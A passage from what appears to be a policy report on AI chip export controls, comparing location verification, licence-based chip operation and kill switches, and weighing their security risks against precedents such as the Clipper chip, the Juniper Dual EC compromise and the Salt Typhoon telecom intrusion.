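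Semiconductor Engineering describes a less intrusive technique that checks only whether neighbouring systems stay together. A machine that no longer detects its usual neighbours has probably moved, and the check can show this without recording any machine's location. It would work better against the theft of a few machines than against the diversion of a whole data centre, because machines moved together would still have the same neighbours. Grunewald told Transformer that some smuggled shipments contain 10,000 processors and go straight into a data centre.

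#### Separating location from control

The case for a location check without a kill switch depends on keeping the two separate, and some supporters have been less strict about this than others. IAPS lists "region locking", a form of geofencing that could slow or stop a chip, among the actions regulators could take with location information. It leaves the details outside its study, and the timing method does not need region locking. A chip that can only sign a challenge has no command for an attacker or a government to misuse. Adding region locking would require a further engineering decision and, for an American mandate, a further policy decision.

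### How Fleet Intelligence compares

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a working example, though Nvidia built it for more than location. The company demonstrated the location feature privately before releasing it. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as optional software that customers would install themselves, and that would estimate a chip's location from the timing of communication with servers run by Nvidia. It would work first on Blackwell processors, which have more extensive attestation functions, while Nvidia explored ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere models. Nvidia announced the product in December 2025 and has since made it compulsory for some foreign cloud companies.

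CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese news report based on The Register, explains how Nvidia's location verification software works. Nvidia gives each data-centre processor a digital certificate during manufacturing. Once the processor is running, the software collects its power consumption, temperature, hardware state, system configuration and network delay. It signs this data with the certificate and sends it to Nvidia's attestation server. Nvidia and BIS inspectors can then compare the result with the data centre named in the export licence.

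The location part of Fleet Intelligence resembles delay-based verification, in that a certificate identifies the chip and network delay limits where it can be. The main difference is how much other information it collects. Temperature and power readings help a data-centre operator, for example to find a processor that is about to fail, but they aren't needed to calculate distance. By the CAIS Action Fund's own reasoning, the power readings could expose training schedules. A customer that uses Fleet Intelligence therefore discloses more to Nvidia than a minimal location rule would require it to disclose to anyone.

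The US government receives less information, because cloud companies will use the tool to answer BIS checks, not to send BIS a continuous feed. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA will Einsatzorte und Cloud-Zugriffe stärker kontrollieren*, so the company does not treat the software as a complete replacement for inspection.

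### Cost and feasibility

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only, delay-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is a small fraction of the roughly $12 million that the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to spend on the bill, mostly on staff. According to IAPS, the difficult part of the network is choosing where to place the servers. The operator needs enough of them, close enough to the approved sites, and must revise their placement as internet routes change.

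The chips appear to need only modest changes. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a former Intel firmware engineer who says Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, because its processors already have the hardware to communicate with a landmark server. Dorsey reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 processors. Nvidia's private assurance to Representative Foster that it could implement the measures is weaker evidence, because the company's representatives never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America.

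Fleet Intelligence is stronger evidence than any of these statements, since customers already use it. The Semiconductor Industry Association's description of on-chip mechanisms as "potentially infeasible" is now hard to defend for a software check on recent Nvidia chips in connected data centres, though it is easier to defend for older chips, isolated sites and other manufacturers. The tool covers 100,000 or more processors, but they belong to customers who installed it willingly, so their use of it does not show how well it would work against an owner trying to defeat it.

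#### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a CSET study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares the options more systematically. It examines five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks around a chip, and delay-based verification.

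The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay-based verification currently meet all four criteria. The other methods are not secure enough, and some are also not verifiable or accurate enough. He and his colleagues recommend that BIS at first accept any method that meets the criteria. This standard is stricter than the Chip Security Act's, because the bill also allows companies to certify their own chips.

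The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two qualifying methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based verification in any scenario. However, the scenarios come from a model, and nobody has data on how real smugglers would respond to either method. Feldgoise himself says that delay-based verification has "serious limitations" that reduce its usefulness.

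The summary on CSET's *export controls* page therefore recommends combining a delay-based system with a small number of physical inspections. Writing for IAPS, Avellar similarly proposes that timing checks provide the first warning and that an anomaly trigger a video or on-site inspection. She is more willing than CSET to use video because it costs less than a visit, but she acknowledges that an owner could stage the scene or generate false footage with AI. Remote checks can cover every connected chip repeatedly, and inspectors can also examine chips that are disconnected or switched off.

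### What a location check misses

A delay-based check works only on a chip that is running and connected, so, as Avellar notes, it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse before installation. Smugglers often act at those stages, so a diverted chip might never answer a challenge.

The exporter can still notice that silence. If a buyer was due to install 1,000 chips in June and none has responded by August, the exporter has reason to ask why. But construction delays and network faults can also cause silence, so it is weaker evidence than a reply from the wrong place. The value of the system depends on how quickly someone follows up and whether that person can visit the site. BIS has few people to do this, but the check would at least help it decide where to send them.

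Location checks also detect smuggling only after it has happened. If a company checks its chips once a week, a smuggler can remove one the day after a successful check and have six days before the chip misses the next one. More frequent checks would shorten this delay but could not eliminate it. Avellar describes all the mechanisms she reviewed as ways of detecting violations rather than enforcing the rules, and says the authorities must investigate and act on the results.

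A correct location also doesn't establish who is using a chip. The Atlantic Council's commentary supports the bill but says that location data must be combined with information about a company's owners, management and control over remote access. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would pass every check, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and a third of the part suitable for training the most advanced models. These figures are uncertain, since ChinaTalk had put the overall share above a third in April. BIS addressed the practice separately in November with a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than a small amount of computing power.

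Supporters say the check would be useful even if it did not stop all smuggling. AI Frontiers argues that even an imperfect system would give BIS an early signal and raise the risk of being caught. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes in its commentary *The Chip Security Act* that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, but says the hardware would need much more research. It expects software to deter large projects most, because the smuggler would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips at once. Feldgoise agrees that the added cost could deter some smuggling, but says nobody can know how much.

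Location verification deters smuggling through the consequences for the buyer. A cloud company that wants to keep buying American chips has a strong reason to keep them where it promised, since one failed check could lead to an inspection and the loss of future supplies. A shell company set up to make a single purchase has much less to lose. It can disappear once the chips have left, and the chips will keep working in China because a location check doesn't disable them.

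## The case for chips that need a licence to keep running

Neither export controls nor location checks can stop a chip once smugglers have it. Burga points out in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that export controls do nothing to limit what a smuggled chip can be used for. Supporters of licensed operation want the chip itself to enforce the rules by slowing down or stopping if the issuer refuses to renew its licence.

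A licence that must be renewed would make smuggled chips worth much less to buyers. Suppose an AI chip is worth running for four years. If the only safeguard is a location check, the buyer of a chip diverted soon after delivery still gets nearly all four years of use. If the chip needs a new licence every three months and the issuer refuses the next one, the buyer gets at most three months, or about 6 per cent of that time. This argument assumes that the issuer learns of the diversion and that the buyer cannot disable the mechanism.

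### Foster's two proposals

Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, was pressing for licensed operation before the Chip Security Act existed. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) described his plan for a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. The startup restriction would be more complex to build than tracking, but Foster thought it was time to discuss both with chipmakers. He warned that Americans would at some point discover the Chinese Communist Party or its military using large arrays of chips to design weapons.

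The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored ten days later, required only location verification, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. In November 2026 he announced that he would pursue the other half of his plan in a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, advanced processors would need licences to operate and would each have to verify their licence before connecting. Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli news report, describes an active licence as a condition for running the chip at all.

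How well a licence works would depend largely on how often the chip had to check it. A chip that checks only when it boots can run indefinitely if nobody restarts it. The detailed designs avoid this by making the chip check again whenever its allowance runs out.

### How the chip counts down

Petrie (2024) presents the most concrete design, which he calls offline licensing, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. He built on two earlier reports, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. The RAND report divided the system into a permission, a meter that measures use and a throttle that slows or stops the chip.

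In Petrie's design the chip's firmware contains a regulator's public key, and the regulator signs permissions with the matching private key. Each permission is a small file containing an allowance of use, the identity number of one chip and a serial number. This file is separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a company. The chip handles it as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a permission.
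2. It checks the signature against the public key, confirms that the file names this chip, and confirms that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If the file passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
5. At zero the chip halts and looks for another permission. If it finds none, it refuses to compute until the owner supplies one.

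The signature prevents an owner from forging a licence, the identity number prevents one licence from unlocking more than one chip, and the serial number prevents a licence from being reused.

Petrie measures use in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because they roughly track running time and every AI chip can count them. His sample permission allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about six days on a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the RAND study considered other measures of use, including energy and the amount of data moving between chips. Training a large model requires heavy traffic between chips, so limiting that traffic could block large training runs while still allowing smaller jobs.

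#### A three-month permission and a missed renewal

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia receives a chip with a three-month permission. At 2 billion cycles a second, 90 days of continuous running requires an allowance of:

90 days × 86,400 seconds × 2 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> cycles

The owner applies for the next permission on day 70 and stores it on the chip, which switches to it on day 90 with only a brief check. If the owner forgets to apply, the chip halts on day 90 but is undamaged, and it starts again when it receives a new permission.

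Suppose a smuggler unplugs the chip on day 30 and ships it to China. In Petrie's minimal design, switching a chip off cancels the rest of its current permission, so the smuggler loses the other 60 days and needs a new file to restart the chip. But an honest owner whose data centre has a power cut on day 30 also loses 60 days. A more elaborate version could store the remaining time in secure memory, which would protect the honest owner but also give the smuggler 60 days of use in China.

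A licence does not show whether a chip has been moved. A front company in Malaysia could keep applying for renewals and forward the licence files to China, where they would work equally well. The issuer can refuse only after it learns of the diversion in some other way, such as an inspection or a location check. Licensed operation therefore needs location verification or something like it, so the two measures complement each other.

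### The difference from a kill switch

Unlike a kill switch, licensed operation doesn't depend on a command reaching the chip, so a smuggler can't defeat it by cutting the connection. It also suits data centres that keep their machines off the internet. An owner could collect the chips' identity numbers, apply for a licence by email and receive it on physical media, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests.

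In Petrie's design, the issuer cannot cancel a permission the chip has already accepted, so the owner knows how much use remains and can plan around it. A kill switch, by contrast, could stop the chip at any moment. CNAS compares the arrangement to product licences that unlock proprietary software.

The issuer could still stop all licensed chips by refusing every renewal, though only after their current and stored permissions ran out. Some supporters consider this an advantage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the mechanism a "controllable pause button" with which governments or international bodies could halt large-scale AI development. Petrie suggests that regulators could delay permissions if a frontier AI system proved to have very dangerous capabilities. An owner therefore knows the terms in advance only if the issuer has also committed to clear rules for renewal.

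### Safeguards in the designs

The most ambitious safeguards appear in a three-part series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. This processor would see the data entering and leaving the chip and could enforce rules, such as requiring an unexpired licence for large computations. The series is mainly about agreements between rival states, the subject of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). Because such states would not trust one another or any single regulator, the designers pay close attention to who controls the mechanism.

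#### Several signers

Petrie suggests that each permission could require signatures from several regulators, or from a set fraction of an approved group, such as two-thirds. Suppose three bodies hold keys and each permission needs two signatures. A thief would need to steal two keys to forge a permission, and no single body could grant or block a renewal. If all three had to sign, forgery would be harder, but any one body could stop the chips by refusing.

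He would keep chipmakers out of these decisions, though they could still deliver the files, because they might approve doubtful applications to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. FlexHEG would let the parties choose who sets a chip's rules, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds that different kinds of update could need approval from different groups.

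In the firmware design, shared signing does not protect the key that the chipmaker uses to sign the firmware containing the licensing mechanism. Anyone who stole that key could replace the firmware with a version that ignored permissions.

#### Open designs and outside testing

CNAS says licensed operation needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. FlexHEG requires open-source designs that outsiders can audit and a way for third parties to verify that a finished system works as expected. Petrie wants researchers independent of the chipmakers to test the system by attacking it before release, and wants people who privately report flaws to be rewarded. He suggests that chipmakers pay the rewards, which would give them a reason to make the design secure.

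Chipmakers could deliver licensing soonest on proprietary chips, but that version would also be the hardest to inspect. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that auditors may struggle to confirm that the firmware on these chips does what its makers intend. A separate guarantee processor would be easier to audit but would take longer to build.

#### Limits on what a permission can demand

The licence Petrie proposes grants only running time. It gives no access to the customer's data and no control over which programs run. A regulator might still ask for the owner's identity, location and purpose before issuing one. Petrie and Aarne also suggest renewing the licence only if there is evidence that the owner has kept to agreed limits on use.

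A flexHEG could enforce much more detailed rules. For example, it could refuse to continue a training run unless the developer tested the model's capabilities at regular intervals. To protect privacy, Petrie and colleagues would let the processor confirm, for example, that a model used less than a certain amount of computation without revealing the exact figure. Their possible baseline rules also include "irrevocably allowed workloads".

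The designers want flexibility, but this makes it harder to keep firm limits on the group in charge. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an authorised update could change the rules for approving later updates, so the group could relax the restrictions on its own power. Fixing some restrictions permanently would prevent this, but nobody could then correct them if they proved mistaken.

#### Resistance to tampering

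CNAS proposes introducing protection in stages, starting with a firmware update. Later chips would be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves lasting marks, and eventually tamper-proof. Tamper evidence is useful in a data centre that inspectors can visit, but a smuggler who has already moved a chip to China has little reason to worry about marks on it.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between checking a chip's past use, for which tamper evidence is enough, and controlling its future use, which needs an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules. In the flexHEG design, the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys when it detected interference, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip. The designers would keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely and use it as a kill switch.

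A false alarm could still ruin an honest customer's chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms could cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. If one chip in 10,000 triggered by mistake each month, a cluster of 100,000 would lose ten chips monthly.

#### Allowing for late renewals

Petrie would let a chip store several permissions, which is the closest the proposal comes to a grace period. A spare three-month permission would keep an honest owner's chip running through a lost application or a slow decision, but it would also give a smuggler up to three more months. To prevent hoarding, Petrie suggests that before issuing more permissions, regulators ask for signed evidence from the chip that it has used its earlier ones. O'Gara and colleagues describe another option, in which a chip whose permission has expired runs at reduced speed instead of stopping.

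The chip's memory limits how short the permissions can be. One secure way to record a used permission is to burn a tiny one-way fuse, but Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each permission takes one fuse, five years of continuous running would use 20 fuses with three-month permissions and more than 300 with six-day permissions. Longer permissions are therefore more practical, but they also let a diverted chip run for longer.

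FlexHEG has a renewal cycle even without separate licences. Its guarantee processor could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Whoever approved those updates would in effect be licensing the chip, so the safeguards on permissions would have to cover updates too.

### What exists and what is still missing

Manufacturers already sell many of the parts needed for such licensing. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions on some Intel chips. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes firmware checks and protection against reinstalling older firmware, two of the features Petrie's design needs. Nvidia also restricted cryptocurrency mining on some processors in 2021. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler than that because the chip would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

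These products show that a manufacturer can limit its own chips, but using the technology to enforce export controls is harder. CNAS notes that commercial versions are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Petrie says that his own firmware version is "not fully secure", though it might make workarounds unreliable or very expensive. In December 2024, CNAS was still calling for public funding of research into such mechanisms.

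Progress since then has been mainly in checking chips rather than stopping them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, cannot withhold permission to run. The flexHEG work includes a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing ways to produce credible records of how a model was trained. No chipmaker appears to have publicly tested an AI chip that stops when a regulator's permission expires. O'Gara and colleagues called research on licensing for AI chips "nascent" in 2025. Their open questions included which kinds of use to meter and how to verify permissions across hundreds of thousands of chips.

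The designers' estimates of the time required depend on the version:

| Stage | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Firmware proof of concept | 3 months (Petrie) |
| More robust firmware | 6 months, with deployment possible within a year (Petrie) |
| Adequate hardware security | 18 months to 4 years (CNAS) |
| Built-in flexHEG hardware displaces older chips in frontier AI development | 3.7 to 7.9 years (Petrie and Aarne) |

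Petrie made his estimates without access to the chips' internal designs and called them rough. They count from when the chipmaker agrees to help, because only it can sign new firmware. Petrie and Aarne's longer estimate allows one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to replace the old ones. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034, well after the series' own goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. This is partly why the series also covers the option of adding components to existing chips.

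These forecasts come from a small, overlapping group. Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report and the flexHEG series, and Kulp and Petrie contributed to O'Gara's paper, so their agreement that licensing is feasible is not independent confirmation.

None of the versions would reach chips already smuggled into China, because a firmware update works only if someone installs it, and an illicit owner has good reason not to. For legitimate owners, Petrie suggests making the update compulsory where the law allows, or making it a condition of keeping the warranty.

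Supporters also disagree about whether to require the technology. Burga warns that a blanket mandate could force companies to adopt mechanisms that are not yet commercially viable. He would instead use export access to reward companies for developing them. Under the rules in force when he wrote, a company in a partly restricted country could receive up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without an export licence. In less trusted countries, Burga would have cut this limit to 200 for ordinary chips and kept the higher limit for chips with certified security features, which could include renewable licences. He would have barred sales of even the certified chips to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the protections.

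Foster's plan would instead legally require licences for advanced processors. If his 2027 bill sets a deadline of a year or so, chipmakers could probably meet it only with firmware, which is the least secure option. A requirement for hardened hardware would need a much later deadline, and smugglers could keep diverting unlicensed chips until then.

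## Whether these features make chips easier to attack

Any new function adds to a chip's attack surface, the points where an attacker could try to enter or misuse the chip. Location checks and licences do this, as do the updates and monitoring tools that chipmakers already supply. The risk a feature adds depends on who would attack it, what they would gain, and whether they could already gain the same through the signed firmware, update channels and attestation keys in current chips.

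### What attackers can already do

Firmware controls how a data-centre chip starts, how fast it runs and how much power it draws. The chip accepts new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it, so someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could write firmware that stopped the chip, falsified its results or copied a customer's data. But the thief would still have to get that firmware onto each machine, either by breaking into the owner's network or by compromising the manufacturer's update channel. Careful owners also test an update on a few machines before installing it on thousands.

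Chips can also shut themselves down already. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, a column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, gives the example of a chip that stops when its sensors detect dangerous heat. He says remote disabling usually works through software, firmware or licensing controls. A manufacturer would therefore only have to invent a way for an outsider to order the shutdown. Sharma finds no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has acknowledged disabling commercial chips over an export violation, so there is no public record of how secure such a system would be.

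Attackers can also get in through the server that holds the chip. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets staff manage the server remotely and usually turn it off. The security firm Eclypsium used weaknesses in this kind of equipment to change the answers of an AI model running on an Nvidia platform, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. In one test, the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack requires access to the right network and works only if the operator has left certain protections off. Nvidia replied that the research contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections block the attack. Even so, an intruder who can change a model's answers could do far more harm than one who learned a chip's location.

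Chips with no tracking function have serious flaws too. Researchers at New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested seven AI accelerators of the kind found in phones and sensors and found that malicious apps could misuse six of them to perform privileged operations, according to The New Indian Express' *AI chips inside everyday devices emerge as new cyber risk*. The finding shows that location checks are not the only source of risk, but it also supports the chipmakers' general worry, because it shows that manufacturers often ship flawed code.

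### How attackers could misuse attestation

Recent Nvidia chips already use remote attestation. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence compares a chip's signed report of its firmware with a list of approved versions, using an attestation service that Nvidia runs. The tool monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors, but its attestation covers only the last two, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. A rule requiring attestation would therefore add little to the newest chips and more to older ones.

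An attacker who can forge an attestation can misrepresent a chip's identity or the software it is running. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat some forms of hardware attestation. The New Indian Express reports that a team at ETH Zurich found a flaw in AMD server processors that could let a dishonest cloud provider forge attestations and read customers' encrypted memory. AMD has issued patches for the flaw.

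Physical access is a serious weakness for export controls because the smuggler owns the chip and can work on it for months in private. If the smuggler copied the chip's secret key to a computer in Malaysia, that computer could answer location checks while the chip ran in China. Breaking attestation this way would deceive the chipmaker and BIS, but it would not expose the smuggler's own data or help a stranger break into an honest customer's data centre.

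A customer who rents a chip is more exposed to forged attestation. Some cloud companies offer confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory so the company running the server cannot read it. The customer relies on attestation to confirm this protection is on. If a dishonest host forges the attestation, the customer may send its data to an unprotected machine.

A location rule could give more people a reason to look for that weakness, though it would not create it. The CAIS Action Fund values the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. Smugglers with goods that valuable could fund research into forging attestations, and dishonest hosts might later use the same techniques against customers. Chipmakers would also have more reason to fix the flaws, so the net effect on customers is uncertain.

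### What a location check adds

#### Stealing location data

Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law fears that a spy might exploit the tracking function to locate chips in military and government systems. But the timing method can often place a chip only within a radius of hundreds of kilometres, so a spy would rarely learn more than its country or region from a single reply. Designers can also prevent strangers from measuring the distance by making the chip check the landmark server's signature before it replies.

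The records are a more attractive target than the chips themselves. If Commerce kept the register that the House drafts allow, someone who broke into it could learn the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Export licence files and chipmakers' sales records already contain some of this information, but a register would keep it up to date. Leaving the records with separate companies would avoid most of the added risk.

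#### Breaking in through the new code

An intruder might also look for a mistake in the software that handles the location check. The intruder's gain would depend on what that software could do. A small program that passes messages between a landmark server and the chip's existing attestation function does not need permission to change firmware or read a customer's files. If the manufacturer put the program's function in the chip's firmware instead, a mistake could expose much more.

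Fleet Intelligence uses the safer arrangement, and Nvidia describes its data as read-only. But if attackers used the update channel to replace the program with their own version, that version could do whatever the owner's system permitted. Owners can limit this risk by giving the program few permissions, allowing it only outgoing connections, and reviewing updates before installing them.

Any monitoring program carries this risk. Customers who chose Fleet Intelligence accepted it, but a mandate would extend it to owners who would otherwise have refused the software. The CAIS Action Fund says a location check introduces "no new hardware vulnerabilities" because it extends attestation functions that chips already have. That is correct for a software-only check, but the check could still introduce software vulnerabilities. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech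 That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, which carries a Reuters report, cites unnamed software experts who said Nvidia could build the check without compromising its products' security. That is plausible, but even if a careful manufacturer could do this, some products that satisfy the law might still be insecure.

O'Grady's warning about old chips and Reber's warning about permanent flaws apply mainly to functions that nobody can replace. The New Indian Express reports that Kaspersky, a security company, found a flaw in the BootROM of several Qualcomm chips. BootROM is start-up code that the manufacturer builds permanently into the chip, so an ordinary update cannot rewrite it. A location check that runs as a separate program avoids this problem.

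#### Causing false alarms

A location system would also create a new opportunity for sabotage. If an attacker flooded the landmark servers with traffic, thousands of honest customers' chips could fail their location checks at once, though the chips would keep running. Under the committee version of the Chip Security Act, companies would then have to verify those chips or report them to BIS. Investigators might spend weeks on false alarms, which could help a smuggler who was moving chips at the same time.

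That would change if a chip needed a recent successful location check to renew its licence. A long enough attack on the landmark servers could then stop honest customers' chips, even if the attacker hadn't stolen a key. A licensing system would therefore need to extend licences automatically when the servers failed.

### What three earlier systems show

Nvidia's David Reber and O'Grady cite the Clipper chip as a warning against built-in access. The later compromise at the network equipment maker Juniper and the intrusion into American telephone companies are more useful examples because attackers actually broke in.

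#### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993, encrypted telephone calls. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how the government's access worked. At the start of each call, the chip sent a copy of the call's encryption key, locked with a second key unique to that chip. Two agencies each held half of the second key, so agents conducting a wiretap had to get both halves.

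In 1994 Matt Blaze was a researcher at AT&T, the only company that built a full product around the system. That year he tested a related device that the National Security Agency (NSA) had given him. He found that users could defeat the safeguard meant to make them send a working copy of the key. They could then keep the strong encryption and leave the government with a useless copy.

The flaw let users shut the government out. O'Grady is wrong to write that it "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". NIST, the federal standards agency, quoted Blaze's draft in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* as saying that none of his methods let an attacker read encrypted traffic. NIST was defending a government programme, but Blaze's later account describes the same finding. The closest parallel among AI chips is a smuggler faking a chip's location, which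 also defeats the government's control without exposing the user's data.

Blaze did see a danger to users in the database of keys the government would have kept. It would have grown over time and attracted anyone who wanted to listen to the calls. He thinks this danger and the cost of special hardware, when software encryption was becoming almost free, would have doomed the system even without the flaw. A software location check avoids the hardware cost, and a leaked register of locations would be less dangerous than a leaked database of decryption keys.

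#### The Juniper compromise

The Juniper case concerns Dual EC, a random-number generator designed by the NSA. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders cannot guess. Dual EC produced them using a public constant, and anyone who knew a particular secret number related to that constant could observe a little of the output and predict the rest. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened after Juniper adopted it:

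1. In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to the software of its NetScreen devices, which companies use to encrypt connections between offices. Juniper chose its own constant and has never explained how, so outsiders do not know whether anyone held the matching secret.
2. In 2012 an intruder gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced the constant with another, presumably one whose secret the intruder knew.
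3. Until December 2015 Juniper's official releases contained the intruder's constant, so the intruder could probably decrypt customers' connections.

Changing the constant let the intruder use its own key instead of having to steal Juniper's. The new output looked just as random as the old, so no test of a finished device could have revealed the change. Juniper had also said that a second generator would protect customers, but a programming error kept it from ever running, and the laboratory that certified the software missed the error. Juniper finally discovered the intrusion through an internal code review.

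A kill switch could fail in the same way. The chip would use a stored public key to check that a stop command was genuine. An intruder who could alter the firmware before the manufacturer signed it might replace that key with their own, and then send commands that the chip would accept. Requiring several signers would not help if the intruder replaced every signer's key. The same change to a location check would gain the intruder much less, perhaps only the ability to measure a chip's approximate distance from a server.

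The comparison with Juniper is imperfect, because an intruder with that much access to a manufacturer's firmware could sabotage chips even if they had no kill switch. But Checkoway and colleagues point out that an intruder who adds secret access to a product usually has to make extensive changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice. Juniper's product already contained the access mechanism, so the intruder only had to change a few values. A built-in kill switch would similarly make sabotage easier to hide, and it would let the attacker choose exactly when it happened. The researchers argue that anyone proposing a new system of government access to encrypted data should have to show that nobody could subvert it this way, and it would be reasonable to require the same of anyone proposing a kill switch.

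#### The telecom wiretap systems

US law requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In autumn 2024, newspapers reported that a Chinese government group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen and targeted their wiretap systems (The Record, *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) and the FBI confirmed in a joint statement on 13 November that the intruders had copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. They had also stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

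The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems* reports that officials later called the wiretap system "one of several targets" and said it was incorrect to report that the hackers had focused on it. The intruders probably entered different companies by different routes. General weaknesses in the networks may explain much of the damage. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government was warned of such weaknesses four years earlier.

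The case therefore shows that spies will take records of lawful surveillance when they can reach them, but not that the wiretap requirement let the hackers in. *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, March 2026) reported a suspected intrusion into a network on which the FBI manages wiretaps and surveillance warrants. The FBI did not say who was responsible, and any link to Salt Typhoon was unclear. For AI chips, the closest equivalent is a government register of locations and users, which would attract spies even if every chip were secure.

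#### How far the comparison holds

All three systems were valuable to an intruder because they could expose what people were saying. Clipper and Juniper's devices protected the content of communications, and the telecom intruders obtained some calls and messages as well as records of them. A location check gives no access to such content, so these cases provide little support for calling it a backdoor. They do support keeping its code small and splitting its records across several places.

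Remote disabling doesn't expose content either, but it lets an attacker stop a service. A spy who can read messages usually wants to stay hidden, and the Juniper intruder went unnoticed for about three years. Disabling a million chips does damage immediately, but it also reveals the attack, so the owners can start to recover. A hostile state might therefore keep a stolen disabling key unused until a crisis, while a criminal might use it on a few chips to prove that a ransom demand was serious.

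### Why remote disabling carries more risk

An attacker can already stop chips in one data centre by breaking into its management systems. To stop chips worldwide, the attacker would have to break into hundreds of separately protected networks or persuade their owners to install malicious firmware. If a kill switch relied on one signing key, an attacker who stole the key and could deliver the command would avoid much of that work. O'Grady's and Reber's warnings are therefore much stronger objections to a kill switch than to a location check, because a kill switch could let one attack disable many data centres.

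Under licensed operation, someone who stole the key for signing permissions could forge new ones, which would mainly help smugglers keep diverted chips running. To stop honest customers' chips, an attacker would instead have to block the issuer from sending renewals or tamper with the firmware. Blocking renewals would stop chips only gradually, as their existing permissions expired, so the issuer would have time to respond.

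#### Phone locks and user control

Some remote locks have worked on a very large scale. Apple's Activation Lock, introduced in 2013, ties an iPhone to its owner's account, so a thief who erases the phone cannot set it up again without the owner's password. Hundreds of millions of people have used iPhones with this lock, which shows that a manufacturer can build a lock into an ordinary product without making the product unsafe for everyday use.

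A phone lock also limits what most attackers can achieve. Someone who steals an owner's password can interfere only with that owner's devices, rather than with everyone's, as the key to a universal kill switch would allow. Phone locks still depend on the manufacturer's central servers, so Reber's objection to single points of failure still partly applies.

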